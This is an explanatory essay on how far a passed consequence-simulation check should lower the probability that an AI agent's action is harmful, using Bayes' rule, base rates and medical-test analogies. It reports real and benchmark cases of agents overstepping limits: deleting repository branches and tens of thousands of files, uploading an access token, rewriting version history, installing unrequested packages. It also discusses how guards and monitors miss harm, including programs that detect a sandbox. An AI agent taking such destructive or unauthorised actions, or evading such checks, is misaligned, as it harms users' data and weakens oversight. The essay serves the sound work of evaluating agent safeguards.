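# How much a passed consequence simulation should raise confidence that an action is safe

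## What it means for an action to pass a simulation check

A consequence simulation predicts what an action would change. Some AI agents run one before they act. The action goes ahead unless the simulation predicts harm, in which case a guard program stops the action or sends it back for revision. Several research groups published systems of this type in 2026 for agents that operate desktops, browsers and phones.

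An agent here is a language model with tools. The model only produces text, so a surrounding program gives it a task and the current state of a computer, executes the shell command or mouse click the model writes, and returns the result. This cycle often repeats for dozens of steps without a person checking each one. A chatbot's safety filter has to find objectionable content, but *DreamGuard* (2026) points out that an agent's filter has to judge actions and their effects on outside systems.

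It is useful to predict an action's consequences before taking it because many actions can't be undone. *SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a check for phone agents, lists unintended purchases, privacy leaks, lost data and misconfigured settings among the things one wrong tap can cause. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, gives examples from an internal incident log in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. One agent misread an instruction and deleted remote branches of a code repository. In other incidents, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster or attempted migrations against a production database.

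Some harm also appears only later. An agent that deletes log files causes no visible problem until an auditor needs them. An agent setting up a Python project may upgrade the system-wide Python version to get the code running, and so break the package manager and services that relied on the old version. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) observed the Python case in *SAFEPRED*, and recovering from it can require reinstalling the system. A check based only on the current screen and the proposed action will probably approve both actions.

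### One check from proposal to verdict

In response, Chen and colleagues built SafePred, which guards agents that operate a computer through clicks and keystrokes. Its steps are unusually explicit, which makes it a good example.

Before any task, a language model reads the applicable safety documents, extracts their rules and merges duplicates. The designers add one general rule, that actions must serve the user's goal. The result is a numbered list of policies.

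Then the agent proposes an action, and the guard holds it back. A world model, meaning a model that predicts what an action will do to its environment, receives a text description of the screen, the proposed action, the user's task, the policies, the last few steps and the agent's current plan. In SafePred, the world model is a general language model that writes its predictions in words. The short-term prediction covers visible changes, such as which windows open, what text appears and whether a file gets saved. The long-term prediction covers the action's effect on the task as a whole, such as whether it creates an irreversible obstacle. Chen and colleagues chose this over predicting a sequence of future screens because step-by-step forecasts of a changing, possibly hostile interface drift away from reality.

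The world model then lists the policies that the predicted outcome would violate, with an explanation for each, and a fixed rule turns the list into a risk score r(a) for action a. The action passes if r(a) ≤ τ, where τ is a threshold that the designers set in advance. Otherwise, the guard blocks the action and returns guidance on which policy it would break, what would happen, and what to try instead. The agent revises its plan and proposes another action, which goes through the same check, up to a fixed number of attempts.

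One of the published cases shows the whole circuit. A user wanted a shell script that remounts a directory as read-only, and wanted it tested. The agent proposed to save the script and run it with administrator rights. The world model predicted that the terminal would ask for a password and that the agent would type the literal word "password". In the short term the login would fail. In the long term the test would stall, and a made-up credential might end up in a log. This violated a policy against arbitrary decisions and scored 0.8, above the threshold of 0.7. The guidance told the agent to stop at the password prompt and leave it to the user. The revised action was simply to wait, which scored 0.0 and passed. (The prediction here was partly about the agent's own next move, not only about the computer.)

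With SafePred, the agent complied with the safety policies in 99.0% of tasks on OS-Harm, a set of desktop tasks, compared with 87.0% with no guardrail. On WASP, a set of web tasks with planted malicious instructions, it complied in 97.6% of tasks, compared with 54.8%. The 99.0% is a share of whole tasks, counted after any blocking and revision, and it includes tasks in which the agent would never have done anything wrong, so it is not the share of harmful actions that the check catches.

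This procedure involves two tasks that can fail separately: predicting the outcome and deciding whether it counts as harmful. The part of a check that does the second task is called the judge. SafePred gives both tasks to one model in a single prompt. An accurate prediction doesn't help if the judge fails to recognize the harm it describes, and even a good judge can only assess the predicted outcome. *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of the field by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), warns that "an inaccurate future can make an unsafe action appear acceptable".

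The meaning of a pass also depends on whether the agent can ignore the prediction. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) finds that predictions are still unreliable, especially several steps ahead, and distinguishes two ways of using them. In one, the agent may consult the world model and may ignore its forecast. In the other, a gate checks the proposed action and can block it. A pass amounts to permission only when there is a gate, so from here on "the check" means a gate.

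### Predictions, sandbox runs and classifiers

People use "simulation" loosely for several things that produce quite different evidence. An example from *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows the differences well. A user asks a coding agent to remove old build products and recompile. The agent proposes the command `make clean && make`, which runs instructions from a project file called the Makefile. In one project those instructions delete only the build directory, but in another the identical command deletes the source code and its entire version history.

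A classifier judges the proposed action without producing a prediction of its outcome. In Claude Code's auto mode, a language model reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the commands' output, and decides whether to block the action. If the Makefile's contents appear nowhere in what the classifier reads, its input is the same for both projects. Such a check comes close to prediction, because Anthropic instructs the classifier to weigh an action's real effects over its surface wording, but it outputs no predicted outcome that anyone could compare with what later happened. Classifiers are also the most common of these checks in everyday use. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the switch for most subscription plans in August, and reported a test in which the classifier blocked 89% of planted dangerous commands while paid human testers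 caught 13.6%.

In a sandbox run, the system executes the action in an isolated copy of the environment and examines the result. The survey *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes a sandbox as a separate set of files, programs and resource limits in which an agent's actions can run without directly compromising the host machine. Caper, a system by Wu and colleagues, takes a snapshot of such an environment, disconnects it from the network, runs the command and records what it did to files, which connections it attempted and what it printed. A language model reads a short report of these effects and compares them with the user's request. Caper keeps the new state if the model approves and otherwise restores the snapshot. In the case of the Makefile that wipes out the source code, the report shows the deletion because it actually happened in the copy, which Caper can throw away and replace.

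A consequence simulation, as the term is used here, does neither of these things. The world model may well read the Makefile and describe the deletion correctly, but its output is still a prediction, made without running the command. A physics simulator differs in that it steps through explicit equations. Wang and colleagues observe that such a simulator may come with stated conditions of validity, whereas a learned model depends on its training data and on how well it generalises beyond them.

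Wu and colleagues put the alternatives side by side. They built 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command invokes a tool with hidden destructive code, and gave each task a safe twin with the same request and command but a clean tool. The same language model acted as approver throughout:

| What the approver saw | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The dialogue and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
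| The same, plus predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus observed effects from a sandbox run | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Prediction did slightly better than observation at preventing harm, by four tasks out of 102. The two differed much more on the harmless twins. With predicted effects, the approver stayed unsure and kept blocking most of them. An error rate from one kind of check is therefore weak evidence about the error rate of another kind.

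A sandbox run still doesn't prove that an action is safe. It shows one execution, and a program may behave differently the next time, or detect the sandbox and withhold harmful behavior. Rollback can't undo effects that leave the sandbox, such as a message to a remote server, so Caper cuts the network connection. Some actions, such as an agent's taps in a live payment app, can't be run in a faithful copy of their environment, and a prediction may be the only check available.

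### Harm, alarms and error rates

Here, an action is harmful if it would lead to a result that the person responsible for the system would not accept. This depends on the task, not on the check's verdict. Deleting a set of files, for example, may be exactly what one user asked for and a disaster for another. SafePred's policies cover more than harm in this sense. An agent that kept clicking the same bookmark button to no effect received a risk score of 0.8, the same score as an attempt to email the user's task instructions to an outside address. Evaluating a check therefore requires a separate way to determine which actions are harmful.

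The check itself has two possible outputs. A pass means that it reports no harm, and an alarm means that it does report harm. Combined with the truth about the action, that gives four cases:

| | Harmful action | Harmless action |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | harm caught | false alarm |
| **Pass** | missed harm | correct pass |

Four rates follow from the table.

- Sensitivity is the share of harmful actions on which the check raises an alarm: harm caught, divided by everything in the left column. Papers on machine learning call it recall.
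- The miss rate is one minus the sensitivity, the share of harmful actions that pass. Anthropic's term is the false-negative rate.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions on which the check raises an alarm: false alarms, divided by everything in the right column. Chen and colleagues, like Anthropic, call it the false-positive rate.
- The base rate is the share of all actions of this kind that are harmful, before anyone consults the check. It describes the agent and its work, and the check has no influence on it.

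Sensitivity and the false-alarm rate tend to rise together, because a stricter check blocks more harmful actions and more harmless ones. Anthropic published figures for both stages of the classifier in Claude Code. The fast first stage, which is instructed to block when in doubt, missed 6.6% of dangerous actions and blocked 8.5% of harmless ones on its own. Adding the second stage, which re-checks more carefully whatever the first flagged, cut the false-alarm rate to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. Raising a threshold like SafePred's τ makes the same trade, letting more harmful and more harmless actions pass.

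Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is a poor substitute for these rates. If 98 actions in 100 are harmless, a check that passes everything is right 98% of the time but has a sensitivity of zero.

### An agent that deletes old backups

The calculation will use the following example. A company's server is running out of disk space, and an administrator asks an agent to free some. The agent finds several directories of old backups and proposes to delete them. Before the command runs, a world model predicts that the deletion will free disk space without affecting any service. The judge finds nothing objectionable in that outcome, so the deletion passes.

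The deletion could still go wrong if a service reads from a directory that looks abandoned, or if a link inside the directory leads the deletion into live files. The second may have happened in September 2026. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* reports a developer's claim, in a post since removed, that Claude Code deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. SC Media UK's headline, *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, attributes the loss to junctions, which are links that make one directory appear inside another. *Code as Agent Harness* places destructive file operations among the actions that should wait for human approval.

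Suppose agents of this kind propose 10,000 such deletions, of which 200 would be harmful, giving a base rate of 2%. Suppose also that the check has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. These numbers are invented to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

Both error rates describe how the check behaves on actions already known to be safe or unsafe. The administrator knows that the deletion passed the check, but not whether it is safe, and needs to work out how much the pass should raise their confidence that it is.

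## How far a pass lowers the probability of harm

Of the 10,000 deletions in the example, 200 are harmful. The check catches 80% of these, or 160, and passes the other 40. It also flags 10% of the 9,800 harmless deletions, which makes 980 false alarms and leaves 8,820 correct passes.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | 160 | 980 | 1,140 | 14.0% |
| **Pass** | 40 | 8,820 | 8,860 | 0.45% |
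| **All deletions** | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 | 2% |

The administrator's deletion is one of the 8,860 that passed. Forty of those are harmful, so the residual risk, the probability of harm that remains after a pass, is 40/8,860, or 0.45%. The probability of harm was 2% before the check, so the pass raises confidence that the deletion is safe from 98% to 99.55%.

The residual risk is about 0.45%, since 40 of the 8,860 deletions that passed were harmful. It is easy to confuse this with the check's miss rate, which is 20% because the check missed 40 of the 200 harmful deletions. Someone who hears that the check catches 80% of harmful deletions might conclude that a passed deletion has a 20% chance of being harmful, which is about 44 times too high. Baeyens, Serrien and colleagues (2019), in *Questioning the “SPIN and SNOUT” rule in clinical testing*, warn against the same confusion in medical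 tests.

The pass removed 77% of the risk, so a guess of 80% is more reasonable, though slightly high. The difference comes from false alarms, which kept 980 harmless deletions out of the passes and made the 40 harmful ones a slightly larger share of them.

### The same result in odds

Counting works, but every change of numbers needs a new table. Bayes' rule, the theorem for revising a probability in light of new information, gives a shortcut. For a pass it reads:

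P(harm | pass) = P(pass | harm) × P(harm) / P(pass)

The vertical bar means "given", so P(pass | harm) is the miss rate. The same rule holds for harmless actions:

P(no harm | pass) = P(pass | no harm) × P(no harm) / P(pass)

Dividing the first line by the second cancels P(pass) and leaves a relation between odds. The odds of harm are the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm, so a risk of 2% means odds of 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. The relation is:

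odds after a pass = odds before × (1 − sensitivity) / (1 − false-alarm rate)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio of a pass, which is the rate at which harmful actions pass divided by the rate at which harmless ones do. Here it is 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22, so a pass divides the odds of harm by 4.5. Odds of 1 to 49 become 1 to 220.5, which is again a probability of 0.45%. When harm is rare, odds and probabilities are almost equal, so multiplying the probability of harm by the likelihood ratio gives nearly the same result, 2% × 0.22 = 0.44%.

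In medicine, this ratio has been used for decades as the "negative likelihood ratio". A negative test result corresponds to a pass, and the disease to harm. Pewsner, Battaglia and colleagues (2004), in *Ruling a diagnosis in or out with “SpPIn” and “SnNOut”*, write it as (1 − sensitivity)/specificity. Specificity is the share of people without the disease who test negative, or one minus the false-alarm rate. Grimes and Schulz (2005), in *Refining clinical diagnosis with likelihood ratios*, count it as an advantage that the ratio uses all four cells of the table, while sensitivity and specificity each use only two.

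### What a weaker or stronger check would do

The next table varies the sensitivity while keeping the base rate at 2% and the false-alarm rate at 10%, so every row has the same 8,820 harmless passes.

| Sensitivity | Harmful deletions that pass | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2 | 0.01 | 0.02% |
| 80% | 40 | 0.22 | 0.45% |
| 50% | 100 | 0.56 | 1.12% |
| 15% | 170 | 0.94 | 1.89% |
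| 10% | 180 | 1.00 | 2.00% |
| 5% | 190 | 1.06 | 2.11% |

If a check catches half of all harmful deletions, a pass lowers the probability of harm by slightly less than half. At 15% sensitivity, a pass lowers it only slightly, even though the check still stops 30 harmful deletions in every 10,000 deletions checked.

If the check catches only 10% of harmful deletions and also flags 10% of harmless ones, the likelihood ratio is 1 and a pass doesn't change the probability of harm. The same is true at any sensitivity if the check flags harmful and harmless deletions equally often. For example, a check that flagged 80% of each would pass 40 harmful deletions and 1,960 harmless ones, so the risk after a pass would still be 2%.

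*Rule of 100* (Westover, Shapiro and colleagues, 2018) turns this into a quick check for medical papers. If a test's sensitivity and specificity add up to 100%, its result doesn't change the probability that the patient has the condition. Westover and colleagues extracted both figures from 5,311 published abstracts and found 219 with a sum of 110% or less, which they counted as at or near chance. Of those 219 abstracts, 41 presented the test as useful.

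In the last row, a pass is slight evidence of harm, because harmful deletions pass more often than harmless ones. A check could perform this badly if its judge reacts to the wrong features. Suppose it raises an alarm whenever the predicted outcome mentions a directory with an important-sounding name. It would then flag the harmless deletion of an outdated copy of the production database, but pass the deletion of an unlabelled directory that a service still reads from. Similar results have been reported for medical tests. Baeyens and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of physical examinations of the shoulder in which the negative likelihood ratios ran as high as 1.06, the same as in the 5% row. That is close enough to 1 that chance could explain it, but a negative result with that ratio would still give a clinician no reassurance.

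Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, argues that, in general, failing to find a sign counts against a hypothesis if someone looked for it and the sign is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Finding no bear tracks in the snow around a cabin is evidence that no bear came by, unless a friend at the cabin covers up any tracks, since the snow would then be smooth either way. Likewise, in the top four rows of the table, the simulation predicts damage more often for harmful deletions than for harmless ones, so the absence of predicted damage is evidence of safety. Stephens adds that this argument doesn't settle how strong the evidence is. That depends on the two rates, which in the fourth row are so close that the evidence hardly matters.

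### Why an alarm moves the odds further than a pass

The likelihood ratio of an alarm is the sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate. In the example it is 0.8/0.1, so an alarm multiplies the odds of harm by 8, while a pass only divides them by 4.5.

An alarm from this check is stronger evidence of harm than a pass is of safety, because false alarms are rarer than misses. The check flags 10% of harmless deletions and passes 20% of harmful ones. In general, when both error rates are below 50%, an alarm is the stronger evidence if false alarms are rarer than misses, and a pass is stronger if misses are rarer.

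Designers can trade one for the other, sometimes without meaning to. The error rates that Anthropic published for the classifier in Claude Code give an idea of the size of the effect:

| Version of the classifier | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | An alarm multiplies the odds by | A pass divides the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast first stage alone | 6.6% | 8.5% | 11 | 14 |
| Both stages | 17% | 0.4% | about 200 | 6 |

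The second stage made an alarm far more informative and spared users most of the interruptions, but it also made a pass less than half as strong as evidence of safety. The two-stage version is much better for a developer who wants to know whether a blocked command was dangerous, but worse for someone relying on the commands that went through.

A positive result on a medical test can also change the odds of disease much more than a negative one. A third heart sound, an extra beat that a doctor may hear through a stethoscope, is a sign of heart failure. In a study that Pewsner and colleagues examined, hearing it multiplied the odds of heart failure by 18. But only 24% of the patients with heart failure had it, and about 1% of the others, so not hearing it divided the odds by only 1.3. Westover and colleagues compare two hypothetical tests, one with a sensitivity of 30% and a specificity of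 95%, the other with 90% and 85%. A positive result on either multiplies the odds by 6, but a negative result reduces them to 74% of their original value on the first test and 12% on the second. A check's record of justified alarms is therefore a poor guide to how much a pass lowers the probability of harm.

A second asymmetry appears in the probabilities rather than the odds. In the example, an alarm raises the probability of harm by 12 percentage points, from 2% to 14%, while a pass lowers it by about 1.5 points, to 0.45%. The two changes are linked because the probability before an observation is a weighted average of the probabilities after each possible result, as an essay on Read the Sequences, a website of writings on reasoning, explains. Here 11.4% of deletions set off an alarm and 88.6% pass, and 0.114 × 14.0% + 0.886 × 0.45% is about 2%. The administrator already expected a pass,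 so it can't move the probability by many points. The odds give a better sense of what the pass achieved when the difference between 2% and 0.45% matters, as it does for an action that agents repeat thousands of times.

### How misses limit the value of a pass

Suppose the administrator wants a pass to cut the odds of harm a hundredfold. The likelihood ratio, which is the miss rate divided by the share of harmless actions that pass, then has to be 0.01 or lower. That share can't be more than 1, so the miss rate has to be 1% or lower. The check therefore needs a sensitivity of at least 99%, even if it raises no false alarms. The required sensitivity rises to 99.1% with a false-alarm rate of 10%, and to 99.5% with a rate of 50%.

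By the same reasoning, a pass from any check can divide the odds of harm by at most 1/(miss rate). With a miss rate of 20%, that limit is 5, and the example's check already reaches 4.5. Eliminating all its false alarms and changing nothing else would lower the residual risk from 0.45% to 0.41%, while halving its misses instead would lower it to 0.23%. False alarms begin to matter for the strength of a pass when they are very common. At a false-alarm rate of 50%, the residual risk in the example would be 0.81%.

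If a check produces a score, using that score can make a pass somewhat more informative without any change to the model. With SafePred's threshold of 0.7, an action that scores 0.65 passes just like one that scores 0.0, but the two passes may not be equally good evidence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 7,000 of the 8,820 harmless passes and 8 of the 40 harmful ones score exactly zero. A deletion that scores zero then has a 0.11% risk of harm, while one that passes with a higher score has a 1.7% risk, close to the risk before the check. Similarly, Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine advises doctors who want to exclude a disease to look at the lowest levels of a graded test, where the likelihood ratios are smallest.

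### The rule that a negative result rules a disease out

Doctors often skip the calculation and use the rule of thumb that a negative result on a highly sensitive test rules the disease out. The mnemonic is SnNOut, for "sensitive, negative, out", and its counterpart SpPIn covers positive results on highly specific tests. Pewsner and colleagues trace the idea to David Sackett, one of the founders of evidence-based medicine, and others, who argued that such tests make likelihood ratios unnecessary. Nunes de Alencar (2026) reports that teachers still teach the rule as a quick heuristic.

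The rule is exactly right when sensitivity is 100%, because the miss rate and the likelihood ratio are then zero and no harmful case can test negative. CEBM's example comes close. In most healthy people, a doctor looking into the eye can see the retinal veins pulsate, and the pulsation disappears when the pressure inside the skull is too high. In the study CEBM quotes, none of the 43 patients with high pressure had a visible pulsation, compared with 128 of 146 people with normal pressure. Someone whose veins pulsate should therefore not have high pressure.

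The rule becomes unreliable when sensitivity is high but below 100%. *Ruling Out or Ruling In Disease* (Boyko, 1994) found that choosing the most sensitive test doesn't generally produce the lowest probability of disease after a negative result. Pewsner and colleagues describe a website that recommended using the clinical criteria for Alzheimer's disease to rule the disease out, because their sensitivity was 93%. Their specificity was only 23%, so they also flagged 77% of patients without Alzheimer's. The negative likelihood ratio was 0.3, and a patient with a negative result still had a 25% chance of having the disease.

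Boyko's point also applies to checks on AI agents. In the comparison by Wu and colleagues, prediction had higher sensitivity than a sandbox run but blocked far more of the safe twins. If each task that ended in harm counts as a miss, a pass based on prediction divided the odds of harm by about 10, and a pass based on a sandbox run divided them by about 13. There were so few misses that the order could easily reverse in a repeat of the experiment, but the difference in false alarms is far too large to be due to chance.

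The sensitivity figure itself may also be unreliable, for instance because the study was too small. The textbook and a website had both recommended ruling out ascites, a build-up of fluid in the abdomen, in patients with no history of swollen ankles. The study behind this advice included only 15 patients with ascites. Pewsner and colleagues calculated that the true sensitivity could be as low as 68%, which would leave a patient without swollen ankles with a 15.8% chance of ascites, compared with roughly 3% using the study's own figures. The perfect score for retinal veins is also uncertain. A test that detects 93% of cases would still get 43 out of 43 right in about one study in 23, and with that sensitivity a negative result would divide the odds by 12 or 13 instead of ruling the disease out. To show with 95% confidence that a check on an agent has the 99% sensitivity needed for a hundredfold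 reduction, developers would have to test it on about 300 harmful actions, and it would have to catch every one.

Other studies are biased, mostly in the flattering direction. Pewsner and colleagues describe three ways in which this happens, and each could affect a check on an agent:

- *Spectrum bias* arises when researchers compare obviously ill patients with obviously healthy ones and leave out the borderline cases. The retinal vein study did this, since nobody had suspected high pressure in its comparison group. A collection of blatantly destructive commands would flatter a simulation check in the same way.
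- *Partial verification* means that researchers follow up positive results more thoroughly than negative ones. Suppose the company in the example investigates every alarm but hears about only 10 of the 40 harmful deletions that passed. It would calculate a sensitivity of 160/170, or 94%, and a residual risk of 0.11%, about a quarter of the true figure.
- *Incorporation bias* occurs when the test forms part of the standard that it has to match. If developers let the judge's own verdicts help decide which actions in the test set were harmful, some of its misses would enter the record as correct passes.

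Pewsner and colleagues still think the rule can help clinicians who check the evidence behind each test and calculate the probability that remains. They don't think the same probability is low enough in every case. Men with diabetes had about a 3% risk of an early sign of kidney damage after a negative urine test, and patients without swollen ankles had the same risk of ascites. Pewsner and colleagues accepted the urine test as ruling the condition out because guidelines recommend testing these men regularly anyway. They considered 3% too high for ascites, which often accompanies serious illness, and recommended an ultrasound scan.

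## How the base rate of harm changes what a pass means

In the example, a pass divides the odds of harm by 4.5, whatever they were before. Suppose the company also uses the check for two other kinds of deletion. The agent sometimes clears temporary files that it created itself, and 0.1% of these deletions would do harm. It also sometimes deletes undocumented directories on a production server, where 30% of deletions would do harm. Both rates are invented, like the 2% for old backups, and the comparison assumes that the check has 80% sensitivity and a 10% false-alarm rate for all three kinds.

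| What the agent deletes | Base rate | Harmful passes per 10,000 proposals | Risk after a pass | Risk after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own temporary files | 0.1% | 2 of 8,993 | 0.02% | 0.8% |
| Old backups | 2% | 40 of 8,860 | 0.45% | 14.0% |
| Undocumented production directories | 30% | 600 of 6,900 | 8.7% | 77.4% |

The evidence is equally strong in every row, but the resulting risks differ widely. Deleting an undocumented directory after a pass is more than four times as risky as deleting an old backup with no check, and about eleven times as risky as deleting temporary files after an alarm. The check would need a sensitivity of about 99% to bring the risk for undocumented directories down to 0.45%.

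People often overlook the base rate, which psychologists call base rate neglect. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) illustrates this with breast cancer screening, using the same error rates as the example here. If 1% of the women screened have cancer, only about 7% of those with a positive mammogram do, yet physicians often give the test's sensitivity as the probability of cancer. By the same calculation, about 0.2% of the women with a negative mammogram have cancer, and that figure is low more because cancer is rare among the women screened than because of the mammogram result.

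### When 98% of passed actions were harmless

Suppose a vendor advertises that 98% of the actions its check passed were harmless. If the base rate of harm is 2%, a check that passes every action would get the same figure. The check in the example reaches 99.55%, which sounds only slightly better, but it removes 77% of the risk.

The vendor's figure, that 98% of passed actions were safe, is meaningful only when compared with the base rate of harm. If 30% of all the actions were harmful, 98% would be impressive, because a pass would divide the odds of harm by 21. If only 0.1% were harmful, passed actions would be 20 times as likely to do harm as the average action, and the check would be worse than useless. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, world models could miss many of the risky cases and still have fairly high accuracy.

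Where harm is common, a check can score well by raising an alarm every time. R-Judge is a benchmark in which a model reads records of agents' behavior and labels each one safe or unsafe. According to *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), 52.7% of its 571 records count as unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" therefore gets an F1 score of 0.690, higher than several models that have some ability to distinguish safe records from unsafe ones. F1 is an average of sensitivity and precision (the share of alarms that are correct). For a program that always answers "unsafe", F1 = 2π/(1 + π), where π is the share of unsafe records, so its score would fall to 0.04 at a base rate of 2%.

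### Why a benchmark doesn't supply the base rate

The people who build a benchmark choose what share of its cases are harmful. They have good reason to include many, since a test set with 2% harmful cases would need 5,000 cases to contain 100 harmful ones. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven evaluations of programs that look for attacks or anomalies in records of agents' tool use. In the test sets that mixed normal and abnormal cases, 16% to 86% of cases were attacks or anomalies, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

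Abbasi and colleagues calculated how many alerts would be false if attackers had hijacked only 2% of sessions. One of their detectors scored a hijacked session higher than a normal one 87.9% of the time, but it would raise about 12 false alerts for every true one. AlignmentCheck, an existing monitor that uses a language model to review the agent's actions, ranked sessions better on another benchmark, but fewer than one in ten of its alerts would be correct when it used an open model.

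Anyone who treats a benchmark's share of harmful actions as the base rate will trust alarms too much and passes too little when harm is rarer in practice. On a benchmark where half the actions are harmful, the example's check would leave an 18% risk of harm after a pass, and 89% of its alarms would be correct. At a base rate of 2%, the risk after a pass would be 0.45%, and 14% of alarms would be correct.

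*StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that watch for rogue agents, calculates how often an alarm would be correct. Its best monitor, a language model, catches 95.4% of rogue cases and wrongly flags 5.6% of the rest. About 60% of its alarms would be correct at a base rate of 8.1%, which the paper describes as realistic but takes from the share of rogue cases in its test set. If only 1% of cases were rogue, 15% of alarms would be correct, and the chance that a case the monitor passes is rogue would fall from 0.43% to 0.05%.

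A benchmark's error rates can carry over to real use only if its cases, both harmful and harmless, resemble the real ones. When Abbasi and colleagues kept the attack rate at 2% but changed the proportion of harmless sessions that were hard to tell from attacks, the share of alerts that were correct ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%.

The same confusion affects safety benchmarks more generally. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 of them in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on the share of cases with a good or bad outcome. They recommend calling this share an observed frequency, not a probability, and weighting it by how often each kind of case occurs in real use.

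### How often real agents cause harm

Benchmarks can make agents look very dangerous. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), which tests whether coding agents stay within their task, reports that agents modified unrelated files in up to 21.5% of file management runs. They also made unwanted changes to the environment, such as installing extra packages, in up to 53% of system task runs.

Figures for actual damage are lower in records of ordinary use. For *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 20,574 publicly shared coding sessions. They found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. In most of them, the only harm was extra effort or lost trust for the developer. The agent did damage that was easy to reverse in 1,361 episodes and hard to reverse in 11. In one of those 11, an agent rewrote version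 history and deleted uncommitted work, and in another, an agent finalized a release without confirmation.

That comes to about 6.7 damaging episodes per 100 sessions, and one hard-to-reverse episode per 1,900 sessions. The rate per action would be much lower. Tang and colleagues cite a set of 6,000 command-line sessions with more than 355,000 tool calls (single uses of a tool by the agent, such as running a command), or about 59 per session. If the sessions behind the damage rates had all been that long, roughly one action in 900 would have done damage.

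These figures are rough, and some of the errors could be large. The search couldn't find damage that developers never noticed or fixed without comment. The model's severity grades matched those of human experts only 64% of the time, and a few wrong grades could greatly change the count in a category with 11 cases. Developers also stopped some agents before they did more harm. The rate of all such episodes per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, so a base rate taken from old sessions may be too high for a newer agent.

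Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers far more actions but measures how many were irreversible, not how many were harmful. Anthropic had its model Claude classify 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. An irreversible action, such as emailing a customer, can be harmless, and a reversible action can do harm before anyone reverses it. Claude also judged each call in isolation and couldn't tell real actions from tests. The 0.8% is therefore a better guide to how often harm would be permanent than to how often it happens.

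Other companies' figures often count alerts. OpenAI monitored tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents over five months. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts and none reached the highest level. That is at most one in 10,000, but many of the alerts came from staff deliberately testing the system, and the count excludes any harm the monitor missed.

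A check may see only some of an agent's actions, and the relevant base rate is the proportion of those actions that are harmful. In Claude Code's auto mode, file reads and edits inside the project folder skip the classifier, so the actions that reach it are probably more dangerous than average. Anthropic tested the classifier's false alarms on 10,000 real actions and its misses on 52 dangerous ones collected separately, so the proportion of dangerous actions in that test is not a base rate. Users approve 93% of permission prompts, but that doesn't give the base rate either, because people sometimes refuse harmless actions and approve harmful ones.

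A company can get a better estimate of the base rate from its own records, for instance by investigating a random sample of deletions that includes some that passed. The sample has to be fairly large, because if the true base rate were 2%, a company that investigated 150 deletions would still have about a 5% chance of finding no harm.

The share of actions that set off an alarm also contains information about the base rate:

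base rate = (alarm share − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

In the example, 11.4% of deletions set off an alarm, so the estimated base rate of harm is (0.114 − 0.1)/(0.8 − 0.1), or 2%. When harm is rare, most alarms are false, so a small error in the false-alarm rate changes the estimate a lot. If the false-alarm rate were 9% instead of 10%, the same alarms would imply a base rate of 3.4%, and if it were 11%, only 0.6%.

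### Which actions to count

Even with perfect records, the base rate for the administrator's deletion depends on whether we compare it with all the agent's actions, only the agent's deletions, or only the deletions on this server. Suppose harm followed 0.1% of the agent's actions, 2% of its deletions, and one of the 20 deletions on this server (5%). The risk after a pass is then 0.02%, 0.45% or 1.2%. A pass doesn't show which base rate is right, because it divides the odds of harm by 4.5 in each case. If two people disagree about the odds before the check, they will disagree by the same factor afterwards.

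Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that versions of it affect both frequentism, which defines probability as a frequency, and the other main interpretations of probability. Hájek separates the question of what the deletion's true probability of harm is from the question of which probability should guide the decision. The first may have no single answer, because a probability is always relative to some condition, and the deletion can have one probability of harm as an action by this agent and another as a deletion on this server. Hájek concedes that the second question remains open.

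The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class with reliable statistics, but narrow classes contain few cases. One harmful deletion out of 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 25%, which would put the risk after a pass between 0.03% and 7%. The estimate for all deletions is more precise, but it doesn't reflect whatever is unusual about this server.

An average rate of harm across many situations can be badly wrong for a particular one. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) replayed ten incidents in which agents had destroyed something, using two commercial coding agents that ran without supervision. Both agents did harm in every session of one case, a file deletion based on an incident with Anthropic's Cowork product. In the other nine cases, neither agent did harm in any of its 27 sessions. The average over the ten cases is 10%, which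 would be far too low for an administrator whose server resembles the file deletion case.

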